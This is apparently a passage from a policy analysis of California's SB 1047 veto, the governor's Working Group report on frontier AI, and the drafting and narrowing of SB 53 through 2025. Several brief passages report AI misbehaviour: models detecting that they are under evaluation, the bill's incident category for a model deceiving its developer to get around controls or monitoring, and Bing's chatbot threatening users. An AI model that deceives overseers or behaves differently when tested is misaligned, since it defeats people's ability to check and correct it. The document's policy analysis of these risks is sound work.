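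Wiener's conduct in 2025 fits this pattern. In March, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) reported that he wanted to shape SB 53 around the recommendations of Newsom's experts. On 23 June, just after the experts had finished, Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, still described SB 53 as reviving two parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. By July, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a broader bill meant to implement the experts' recommendations.

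After the legislature passed SB 53 in September, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that presented the bill as the work of Newsom's own experts and pointed out that it imposed no new liability for harms caused by AI. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

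All of this could be because Wiener was writing for the governor's signature, because the experts had persuaded him, or both. Stein and Harris, who wanted a liability law, feared that other legislators would also expect Newsom to veto any future bill on AI liability.

Killing a bill is therefore hard to separate from reshaping it. The veto stopped SB 1047, but because Wiener tried again, it also changed where the next negotiation began. SB 53 never contained a release ban, so no committee had to remove one, and anyone who compared only the drafts of SB 53 would miss the largest difference between the two bills. The trade groups understood that the debate would continue. In its statement thanking Newsom for the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) was already urging policymakers to follow certain principles when writing new standards in 2025.

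How much of this counts as industry influence depends on why Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED described SB 1047 as the top target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists in 2024 and reported that it had alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. The heavy lobbying makes influence plausible, but Newsom could have vetoed the bill anyway because he cared about the state's economy or found the bill badly designed.

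### The Working Group and its methods

In September 2024, Newsom asked three people to lead the Working Group: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Wiener's office, they were to help California develop "workable guardrails" based on an empirical analysis of frontier models and their risks.

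The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group sought comments from outside experts and then from the public. More than 60 people and organisations responded, and academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of the submissions. The group summarised the comments without naming who had made them, so readers cannot tell from the report which changes industry asked for. The group took no position on any particular bill.

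The group also took a broader view of evidence than Newsom's message might suggest. It argued that lawmakers can act on harms nobody has yet observed if they have good reason to expect them, just as nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would kill people. It therefore drew on simulations and the history of other technologies as well as tests of AI models.

### What the Working Group recommended

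Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose more about how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release. They also wanted better public information about how people use the models after release. They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for the effects of models in use. The group generally preferred publication to confidential filing because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm.

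The group thought publication was not enough, because a company's knowledge of its own model is limited and its public claims may be misleading. It called its approach "trust but verify" and described third-party risk assessment as essential. Its most specific proposal here was a safe harbour, or legal protection, for independent researchers who test models in the public interest. Some companies' terms of service forbade such research, and researchers who did it anyway risked being banned or sued.

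The group wrote favourably about third-party audits but did not recommend requiring every developer to hire an auditor. Some commenters had warned that the field was immature and lacked standards. A lawmaker who dropped an audit requirement therefore went against the report's general direction, but not against a specific recommendation.

For harms that appear after release, the group proposed a reporting system like those for aircraft accidents and bad reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could report them voluntarily. The group advised the state to begin with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because too many minor reports would hide the important ones, and to lengthen the list as it learned more. Under-reporting is common even where reporting is compulsory. The group also acknowledged that the state would need money and staff to investigate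 the reports.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. But a company could release a model in breach of its own safety plan without doing anything illegal, so the group suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) had gone further and asked for protection of any disclosure about public safety risks, even if nobody had broken a law or a company policy. The group did not decide whether contractors should also be protected. It thought that including them would improve accountability but would require companies to set up more reporting channels.

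The group also considered how a law should decide whom it covers. It compared four kinds of threshold:

- the size of the developer, such as its revenue or number of employees
- the cost of the model, including the computing power used to train it
- the model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities
- the model's impact, such as how many people or businesses use it.

The June 2025 report cautioned against thresholds based on company size, which it called "generally undesirable". DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small if lawmakers counted only employees. A size threshold could also catch a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. But the report said that exempting businesses with low revenue or few employees could be appropriate if lawmakers wanted to protect start-ups.

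The group partly agreed with Newsom about computing power. It wrote that training compute is a poor measure of risk and that lawmakers should not use it alone. But a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders may be able to check the figure, so it could serve as a first filter for models that deserve closer attention. Tests of dangerous capabilities match the purpose of a safety law better, but a developer gets the results only after building the model, and experts had not agreed on which tests to trust. The group wanted officials to be able to adjust the threshold and to replace the measure itself, whichever one lawmakers chose.

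### Why liability and release duties were missing

Bommasani and colleagues neither recommended nor argued against liability or release duties, and they wrote that gathering evidence could go along with other policies. They mentioned liability in passing, mainly as something that companies could reduce by disclosing their practices and letting others verify them. They described litigation as "inherently reactive and piecemeal" and used tobacco as a warning, because lawsuits exposed what the tobacco companies knew, but only after enormous harm to public health.

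In April, two lawyers, Weil and Arnold (2025), objected in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a passage suggesting that insurance could encourage companies to take safety seriously. They argued that a company that never expects to pay for harm has no reason to buy insurance against it, and proposed that the group add a reference to clear liability rules. The final report kept the original wording, and its summary of the public comments does not mention liability.

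Stein and Harris considered this the report's main failure. Harris had reviewed the draft himself, so he knew the project. They pointed to evidence of existing harm, including scams aimed at older people, sexual deepfakes and discrimination by automated systems. These harms are good reasons for some kind of AI liability law, but SB 1047 was about catastrophes and would have done little about most of them.

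The group's historical examples also fit poorly with its silence on release duties. It praised seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation as cases where safety rules and a healthy industry had gone together. In each case, companies had to do more than explain how they managed risk. Carmakers had to fit the belts, and builders had to follow detailed standards down to the height of a stair. A possible explanation is that regulators already knew what worked in those cases. Volvo had introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, nine years before the US government required belts in new cars, and building codes had developed through long trial and error. Nobody had yet found such a simple and well-understood safeguard for frontier models.

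### The case for starting with disclosure

This is the strongest argument that SB 53 and the later RAISE Act became lighter because lawmakers had learned something. SB 1047's release ban depended on someone judging whether a model's risk was unreasonable, and the methods for judging this were weak. Bommasani and colleagues called current tests "nascent and ad hoc". Models could often detect that they were being evaluated, so a test might underestimate the danger. Experts also disagreed about whether AI could cause large-scale harm within months or only after decades. Under those conditions, a release ban could keep a harmless model off the market or give the public false confidence in a dangerous one.

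A detailed rule written too early could also preserve bad practice. The group's example was the internet, whose designers built it for a small community that trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Researchers already knew about the underlying weaknesses, but many of these flaws remained because so much had been built on the original design. Similarly, if a law required particular safety tests, companies might keep using them after better ones existed. Anthropic had made a related argument in 2024, when it asked lawmakers to let companies experiment.

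Rapid changes in AI made this worry concrete in the months after the veto. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 improved partly by using more computing power when answering a question, which a threshold based on training compute does not measure. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its threshold, but the agency would have had to notice the problem first.

Disclosure helps with both difficulties because developers know more about their models than anyone else does. The group compared them with oil companies, whose scientists had modelled global warming quite accurately while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty. Like Woodside of the Secure AI Project, the group favoured "evidence-generating policy", in which companies publish what they know before lawmakers decide which practices to require. The companies already have much of this information, so publishing it should not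 cost them much.

Voluntary disclosures had already given legislators evidence about AI risks. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The Working Group cited both reports as evidence that the risks had grown.

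### How a demand for evidence can delay regulation

Casper and colleagues accept part of this argument. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (a release ban, for example), and process regulation, which governs how they go about it (such as a duty to assess risks and report the results). They write that weak science can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a release ban. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less anyone knows about the risks, the more useful it is to make companies produce information.

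SB 1047 contained both a release ban and requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The weakness of safety science might justify removing the ban, but it does not justify going without the plans and reports in the meantime. Newsom had to sign or reject the bill as a whole, and he signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, so compulsory disclosure came about a year later than it could have. Casper and colleagues also include independent risk assessments in their list of 15 measures for gathering evidence, so by their reasoning, immature science is a reason to keep an audit duty.

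They warn more broadly that companies facing regulation have often tried to delay it by asking for more research. They trace this through the debates over tobacco, acid rain and climate change, and include Newsom's veto message among recent calls for evidence-based AI policy. Stein and Harris more directly compare Newsom's decision to convene experts with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies.

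Companies can also influence what evidence exists. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Even honestly reported evidence can mislead when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues argue that those successes helped engineers dismiss the warnings.

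Much of this criticism applies better to the veto than to the Working Group. Casper and colleagues wrote in February 2025, before the draft report came out, and they thank Rishi Bommasani, the report's first author, for discussing the subject with them. The final report recommended several of the measures they wanted, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also used the histories of tobacco and oil to argue for early action, and warned that the opportunity to regulate AI might not last. The comparison with tobacco companies therefore seems unfair to the experts, whatever Newsom's motives were.

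Weil and Arnold raise a harder problem for the policy-learning explanation. Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid telling companies exactly which precautions to take, but liability lets companies choose their own and makes them pay if they fail to take reasonable care and someone is harmed. A court decides the case afterwards, when it knows much more about what happened. If lawmakers dropped liability because the science was immature, they overlooked that uncertainty is a reason to prefer liability to detailed rules.

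Some caution about liability is still reasonable. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, and insurers may struggle to price a risk with no precedent. Ordinary negligence law still applied to AI companies after the veto, and published safety plans could help an injured person show that a company had been careless. These points make the loss of SB 1047's liability provisions less serious, but they do not show that California had learned it was better off without them.

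Starting with disclosure also works only if lawmakers later act on what they learn. The Working Group's account of tobacco shows how they might not. In the 1960s, cigarette companies lobbied for a single mild sentence on each packet instead of a stronger warning, and weaker federal rules later blocked tougher state action. A light disclosure law can become as entrenched as a badly designed safety standard. Weil and Arnold add that decades of good climate science did not make fossil fuel companies pay for the damage they caused. The Working Group recognised the danger and advised governments to plan how they would use the information they collected.

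Casper and colleagues also answer companies that fear disclosure will lead to stricter rules. They write that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. Anyone who supports learning as a principle has to accept that possibility. By June 2025 the evidence of danger was already stronger than at the time of the veto, and it could support stricter duties as well as more disclosure. But evidence that a model is dangerous does not establish which rule would make it safer, and the experts had made less progress on that question.

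### The experts' ties to industry

Some of the people who wrote the Working Group report had business interests in AI. Casper and colleagues had already criticised such interests in an earlier article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They found that five of the article's 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. The five included Li; Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who became a senior adviser to the Working Group; and Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who reviewed the group's draft. Bommasani was the article's lead author and one of the report's two lead writers.

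The article was updated in October 2024 with a note saying that several authors had other affiliations and were expressing personal views. Casper and colleagues considered this inadequate because the note did not name the companies. Their complaint was about the article, but the same issue arises with the Working Group report, which lists Li and Liang only by their Stanford posts.

The report's contents are somewhat reassuring, because an expert trying to protect AI companies would have had little reason to recommend compulsory incident reporting or legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws in the companies' models. The reviewers also included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about extreme risks from AI. The omission of liability is more open to suspicion, since liability could have cost companies the most, but the group may have thought the subject was outside Newsom's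 request.

Finding a panel of leading computer scientists with no ties to industry would also have been difficult. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. That makes disclosure more important, and the group, which wanted AI companies to be more open, could easily have listed its own members' business interests.

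## SB 53 up to July 2025: published safety plans in place of release duties

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. In March it contained little beyond whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. On 8 July he amended it into a much broader transparency bill, and a week later an Assembly committee made it stricter. SB 53 never restored SB 1047's release ban or liability provisions.

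### The bill before July

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an AI policy archive's copy of the early text, shows how modest the bill was. It covered developers that had used at least $100 million of computing power to train a model. The bill barred them from punishing employees who reported a "critical risk" to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with it. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill also protected employees who reported false or misleading statements about how the company managed such risks.

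SB 53's definition of employees included contractors and unpaid advisers if they worked on critical harm from "covered models and covered model derivatives". Those terms came from SB 1047, and SB 53 did not define them. The drafters had evidently copied the section from the earlier bill without updating the phrase.

CalCompute, a planned computing cluster, was the other part of SB 1047 that SB 53 kept. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 8 April, illustrated the need for it with Washington Post figures showing that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The bill would only have created a 14-person consortium to design the cluster and report by 2027, and only if the legislature provided the money.

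Nobody had sent the committee a timely letter of opposition. The full Senate passed the bill on 28 May by 37 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that some supporters of AI safety laws were disappointed that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements.

SB 53 therefore lacked the duties that had made SB 1047 controversial even before anyone opposed the new bill on the record. Companies may still have talked to Wiener in private.

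### What the 8 July text required

The new text applied to any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started to. It required those developers to produce:

- a published safety plan covering nine subjects "in specific detail", including how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects model weights and how it handles models that it uses only internally
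- a published transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, with the results of its risk assessments and, if outsiders had tested the model, how long they had with it and what the developer had stopped them from disclosing
- a report to the attorney general of any critical safety incident.

The bill listed four kinds of critical safety incident. Three were theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that caused injury or damage. The fourth was a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Senator Scott Wiener's office later called the reporting of such deception a world first. Members of the public could also report incidents.

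Developers could black out trade secrets and security details in what they published, but they had to explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

The table compares this text, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
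| Care | Developers must take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers must describe their precautions and follow their own plan |
| Liability for harm | The attorney general can seek damages, and fines based on training costs | None. Penalties only for breaking the bill's own rules, with the amount left blank |
| Release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer must publish its reasons for going ahead |
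| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down the copies they control | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None. Developers say whether and how they use outside assessors |
| Customer checks | Operators of large computing clusters must check who is training a covered model | None |
| Regulator | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency | No board. The attorney general receives incident reports and can redefine "large developer" |
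| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, including contractors' workers | Protected, including contractors' workers |

Disclosure can partly substitute for the duties it replaced, but not for the customer checks, because malicious actors who rent computing power are unlikely to publish a safety plan. The immaturity of safety science does not explain why the checks disappeared, since a cloud company can ask a customer for a name and a means of payment without having a reliable test for biological risk.

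### Describing precautions and taking care

A company can meet a duty to describe its safety practices without meeting a duty to take reasonable care, and vice versa. If a company tests its model thoroughly for help with biological weapons and adds good safeguards, but publishes nothing about them, it has taken reasonable care but broken the July text of SB 53. A second company might publish an honest plan under which two employees spend an afternoon on the same tests, and then follow it. That company has probably failed to take reasonable care, but it has a fair argument that it complied with SB 53.

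The bill's wording allowed weak answers. A developer had to describe "the extent to which" it would use third parties to assess its risks, so it could truthfully write that it would use none. The committee's staff wrote that the bill set no particular standards for the plans. The bill's opening findings stated that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but this expressed the legislature's intent and created no duty.

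A duty to publish a safety plan is easier to check than a duty to take reasonable care. Anyone can see whether a plan is on a company's website, whereas a court judging reasonable care has to hear experts argue about what a careful developer would have done. The July text also required developers to implement their plans and barred them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, telling its hearing that developers would define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

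This arrangement gives a company a reason to promise less, because an ambitious or precise plan is easier to violate than a modest or vague one. Publication discourages this, because journalists, customers and rival companies can see who has promised little. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, added that courts could use the published plans to work out what counts as an industry standard. If most developers test for a danger, an injured person can point to their plans when suing a developer that did not. Negligence cases could therefore restore some of the duty of care that Wiener had left out of the bill, but only after somebody had been hurt.

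The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to the level of detail. It argued that a company should not have to keep using a safety measure just because the measure appears in its published plan, and compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras. The bill already addressed much of this by letting a developer redact whatever would endanger its security and change its plan at any time, provided it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

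### From 72 hours to 15 days

When incident reporting reappeared in July 2025, the deadline had changed from 72 hours to 15 days, which Anthropic had requested in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new deadline but did not say where it came from, and the passages on incident reporting that it quoted from the Working Group report contain no deadline. New York's RAISE Act kept 72 hours.

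The number is so specific that its match with Anthropic's request suggests the drafters took it from there. They could also have taken it from another reporting law, or decided for themselves that 72 hours was too short.

A company could file the report required by the July text within three days and investigate afterwards, because the report had to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. A longer period has some merit, as a company that has just discovered a theft may not know what the thieves took. The Chamber's coalition argued that even 15 days might be too short for a full investigation. But for stolen weights the delay matters a good deal, because the thieves can copy a model many times in two weeks.

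The committee's staff noticed the gap between the two states' bills and asked whether the attorney general was the right person to respond to an emergency. They proposed a second deadline, which would require a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer would still have 15 days to notify the attorney general. The 24-hour deadline was shorter than SB 1047's for the most urgent cases, but a developer could wait the full 15 days to report a theft if it saw no immediate danger to anyone.

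### What the Assembly committee added on 16 July

Wiener accepted the 24-hour rule as part of a package of changes from Bauer-Kahan's committee, which passed the bill without a dissenting vote. Most of the changes made the bill stricter, and the committee's staff published a reason for each of the main ones.

The largest addition was a yearly third-party audit, starting in 2030. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its safety plan and identify any part of the plan too unclear to judge compliance. This second task addressed the temptation to write vague plans. The auditor would send a short summary to the attorney general, and the company would keep the full report.

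The staff answered the objection that few qualified AI auditors existed by arguing that the state could help create the market by requiring audits, and that more than four years would give it time to grow. They also noted that the Working Group had supported outside assessment, which the July text had left out. Lawmakers removed the audits again in August.

The committee also required developers to state the thresholds at which they would consider a model dangerous and what they would do if it crossed one. Crossing a threshold for the first time became a critical safety incident, so the state would learn of a danger before it caused harm. Developers had to explain each decision to release a covered model. The 8 July text had required an explanation only where the release would pose a catastrophic risk, which few companies would have wanted to admit. The committee redefined a catastrophe as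 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from more than 100. Developers now had to say whether they could promptly shut down the copies they controlled, though the bill did not require them to have that ability.

The blank penalties became three tiers:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first one
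- up to $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing one with it
- up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk, and up to $10 million for later ones.

SB 1047 had larger maximum fines, starting at $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, but the attorney general could seek one from a developer only after harm or an imminent threat. Under the amended SB 53, a company that knowingly failed to publish a safety plan could be fined up to $100,000 even if nobody was in danger. That is a small sum for such a large company, but in this respect SB 53 allowed stronger enforcement before harm occurred than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

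One of the committee's changes, meant to spare start-ups, narrowed the bill's definition of a large developer to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

### Anthropic's proposals and the bill

Anthropic published its transparency framework, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, on 7 July, the day before Wiener's amendments. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited it for the $100 million revenue threshold. This is unusually direct evidence that a company's proposal influenced a change to the bill's text.

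Not everyone in the industry necessarily wanted the revenue threshold. The Chamber's coalition argued that the bill should cover models according to their risk, not developers according to their size, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. A revenue threshold moved the bill further from that position. The Working Group had also disliked size thresholds, except as a way to protect start-ups.

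Anthropic's framework and the 8 July text both relied on transparency, but Anthropic suggested using revenue to decide which companies to cover, while the bill used computing power alone. The framework came out the day before the amendments, too late to have shaped them, though the company could have given Wiener similar advice earlier. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" on the bill. The newspaper's article, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also cited a Politico report that after the Working Group finished, Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions.

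By July 2025, SB 53 reflected several requests that Anthropic had made in its 2024 letter and that lawmakers had refused that year. The bill had no customer checks and no catch-all category of harm. It gave companies 15 days to report incidents and let them decide how strict their safety plans should be. But it still included whistleblower protection for contractors, which Anthropic had wanted to remove.

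But the letter had paired that freedom with liability for developers whose poor safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 gave companies the freedom but left out the liability, so Anthropic's published requests cannot explain the bill's most important omission.

### Why liability and the release ban stayed out

Wiener told the Assembly committee that SB 53 drew on the Working Group's recommendations. The July additions support him, since the provisions on safety plans, test results and incident reports follow the report's advice fairly closely. But the recommendations don't easily explain why the bill lacked a release ban, liability for harm and audits. The early text, archived on 5 March, already omitted all three, and the Working Group did not publish its draft until 18 March. The final report did not advise against any of them.

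Wiener may have introduced a small bill as a placeholder until the experts reported, which would explain why the early drafts were so thin, but he still had to choose what to add in July. He announced his choice on social media in a message that ended "No liability", according to MultiState. The phrase was presumably meant to reassure SB 1047's opponents, and perhaps the governor who had vetoed it. Transformer described the bill as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations "without spooking industry critics".

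Wiener may have anticipated a second veto, which would explain both the early omissions and the July text better than the experts' advice does, but the evidence is circumstantial. Newsom's veto message had not complained about liability, and Wiener did not say publicly that he had left it out to get the bill signed.

Companies' stated preferences help explain why disclosure replaced the older duties. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, presented the July amendments as a way to turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei similarly said that Anthropic already disclosed how it tested for catastrophic risks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later that year, it praised the disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates"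 of 2024. A law that codifies existing commitments adds little burden for companies that keep them, and it gives the state a remedy against a company that stops.

The trade groups were less pleased, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July text outright. The Chamber of Progress also attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that Wiener had already removed. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which included TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition appreciated the new approach to transparency and liability, but it wanted to replace the transparency reports with high-level summaries, punish false statements only if they were intentional or reckless, and give companies at least 60 days to correct violations. Wiener had called his text a "working draft" and invited comments,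 and the coalition wrote that it expected amendments to resolve its concerns.

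## The cuts to SB 53 in August and September 2025

Lawmakers amended the bill twice, but the trade groups still opposed it. On 29 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 53 from its suspense file after removing the third-party audits and raising the revenue threshold. On 5 September the Assembly amended the bill again on the floor, with dozens of additions and deletions. The changes were so extensive that the bill had to go back to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's privacy committee, which had made it stricter in July.

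CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), shows that each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). The full Assembly passed it on 12 September by 57 votes to 7. LegiScan records that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes a day later by 29 votes to 8. No senator had voted against the much thinner bill that the Senate passed in May.

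The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators dated late on 12 September, included an outdated statement from Wiener's office. In it, the office said that the attorney general would receive incident reports and could adjust whom the bill covered, but the amendments of 5 September had removed both roles. The briefing's own summary was correct, but the statement could have misled senators. Newsom signed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), into law on 29 September.

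### What lawmakers cut

The Appropriations Committee gave no reason for its cuts. In September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and listed 13 changes. They did not say whose concerns these were or which change addressed which concern. The staff were not neutral, since in July they had argued for some of the provisions that lawmakers then removed.

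The opponents' letters help fill the gap. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote on 12 July about the first broad version of SB 53, and the Chamber wrote again in September with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The table compares the main cuts with these letters and the Working Group report.

| Change | Trade groups' letters | Working Group report |
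|---|---|---|
| No third-party audits | No request in either letter | Supported outside assessment, but did not recommend compulsory audits |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties raised from $100 million to $500 million | Opposed any threshold based on a developer's size | Called such thresholds "generally undesirable", with a possible exception for start-ups |
| Duties cover only models above the computing threshold | Wanted the bill not to capture all large general-purpose models | Accepted computing power as a first filter, but not on its own |
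| The attorney general can no longer redefine who is covered | Objected to this power | Wanted officials to be able to update thresholds |
| Contractors lose whistleblower protection | Wanted contractors out of the definition of "employee", but suggested another way to cover them | Undecided |
| Risk assessments of internal use become confidential | Wanted less detailed disclosure | Generally preferred publication, with care over specific weaknesses |
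| Developers report stolen weights only if someone is hurt | Wanted "vague triggers" removed | Wanted a short list of reportable harms at first |

Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Neither letter, as the committee printed it, included a request for the ban on local rules, but companies that wanted a single national standard had an obvious interest in that ban.

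### Audits and the revenue threshold

The cut to the audit requirement is the hardest to explain as policy learning. It went against the general direction of the Working Group report, and lawmakers published no evidence to justify it. The privacy committee had already addressed the usual objection, a shortage of qualified auditors, by delaying the requirement until 2030.

Cost does not explain the cut well either, although an appropriations committee is supposed to consider cost. Developers would have hired the auditors, and the attorney general would have received only a short summary. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted a fiscal estimate in which the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff. The estimate attributed these costs to incident reports, investigations and enforcement, and did not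 mention audits.

The trade groups' letters don't show whether industry pressure led lawmakers to cut the audits. The coalition sent its first letter four days before the privacy committee added the audits, and the September letter came after lawmakers had removed them. Opponents had six weeks in between to object in private, but they may not have needed to, because the shortage of auditors had already come up in debates over several other California AI bills. The first audits were more than four years away, so the cut had no immediate effect, and a later legislature could restore them.

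The higher revenue threshold is puzzling for a different reason: both the experts and the main trade groups disliked such thresholds. The Working Group's exception for start-ups hardly fits a company that earns $400 million a year and trains one of the world's largest models. In September the trade groups quoted the Working Group's warning to lawmakers and again pointed to DeepSeek. Even so, the committee's staff listed the increase among the changes made for opponents.

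One possible explanation is that the trade groups did not speak for every company. In its July letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the coalition mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned lawmakers against giving some firms an advantage. A company with revenue between the two figures, or its investors, would have had good reason to ask for the change. Anthropic praised the bill in September for sparing smaller companies, but in July it had proposed a figure of $100 million.

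The amendments also went against Newsom's veto message, which had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models. The July text required a covered developer's safety plan to address its smaller general-purpose models or explain why it left them out. The September text dropped this requirement. Yet Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. If so, the complaint about smaller models was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

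Under the July text, a company below the revenue threshold had no duties. The September text created two tiers, and every developer of a frontier model now has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a short report on each new model. The report covers such things as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It has to address risk only if the developer earns more than $500 million.

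The civil penalty applies to a "large frontier developer", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A smaller company in the lower tier that hid a critical safety incident would therefore break the law without facing that fine.

### Definitions, disclosure and whistleblowers

The final text matches the trade groups' requests most closely in its definitions. In July the coalition complained that three of the bill's terms overlapped: "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident". The September text merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk". The coalition also objected that a catastrophe could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and lawmakers kept only "single incident". The coalition suggested excluding publicly available information and harm to which a model had not materially contributed, and lawmakers added both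 exclusions.

The match is close enough to make influence likely, but the Working Group's advice also supports some of the edits. The group had told lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The coalition quoted this advice in its letter, so lawmakers could have followed the experts and satisfied the companies with the same edits.

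Marginal risk is a weaker reason for the change on cyberattacks. The July text covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The coalition replied that ordinary software could already assist an attack, and the final text covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal with little technical skill directed a frontier model at every step of an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the attack would fall outside the definition. Yet the marginal risk could be large, because the attack might have been impossible without the model. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the law still covers expert-level help to a human.

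The trade groups also won most of what they wanted on the detail of disclosures. In July, developers had to describe their precautions "in specific detail". Now they describe how they "approach" ten subjects. The coalition had asked lawmakers to accept high-level summaries in the model cards that companies already publish to describe a new model, and the final text allows this. Large developers no longer have to disclose:

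- whether outsiders could reproduce their tests
- whether they could promptly shut down the copies they control
- why they decided to release a model, and the limits of the assessments behind that decision
- how long outside testers had with a model and what the developer stopped them from revealing.

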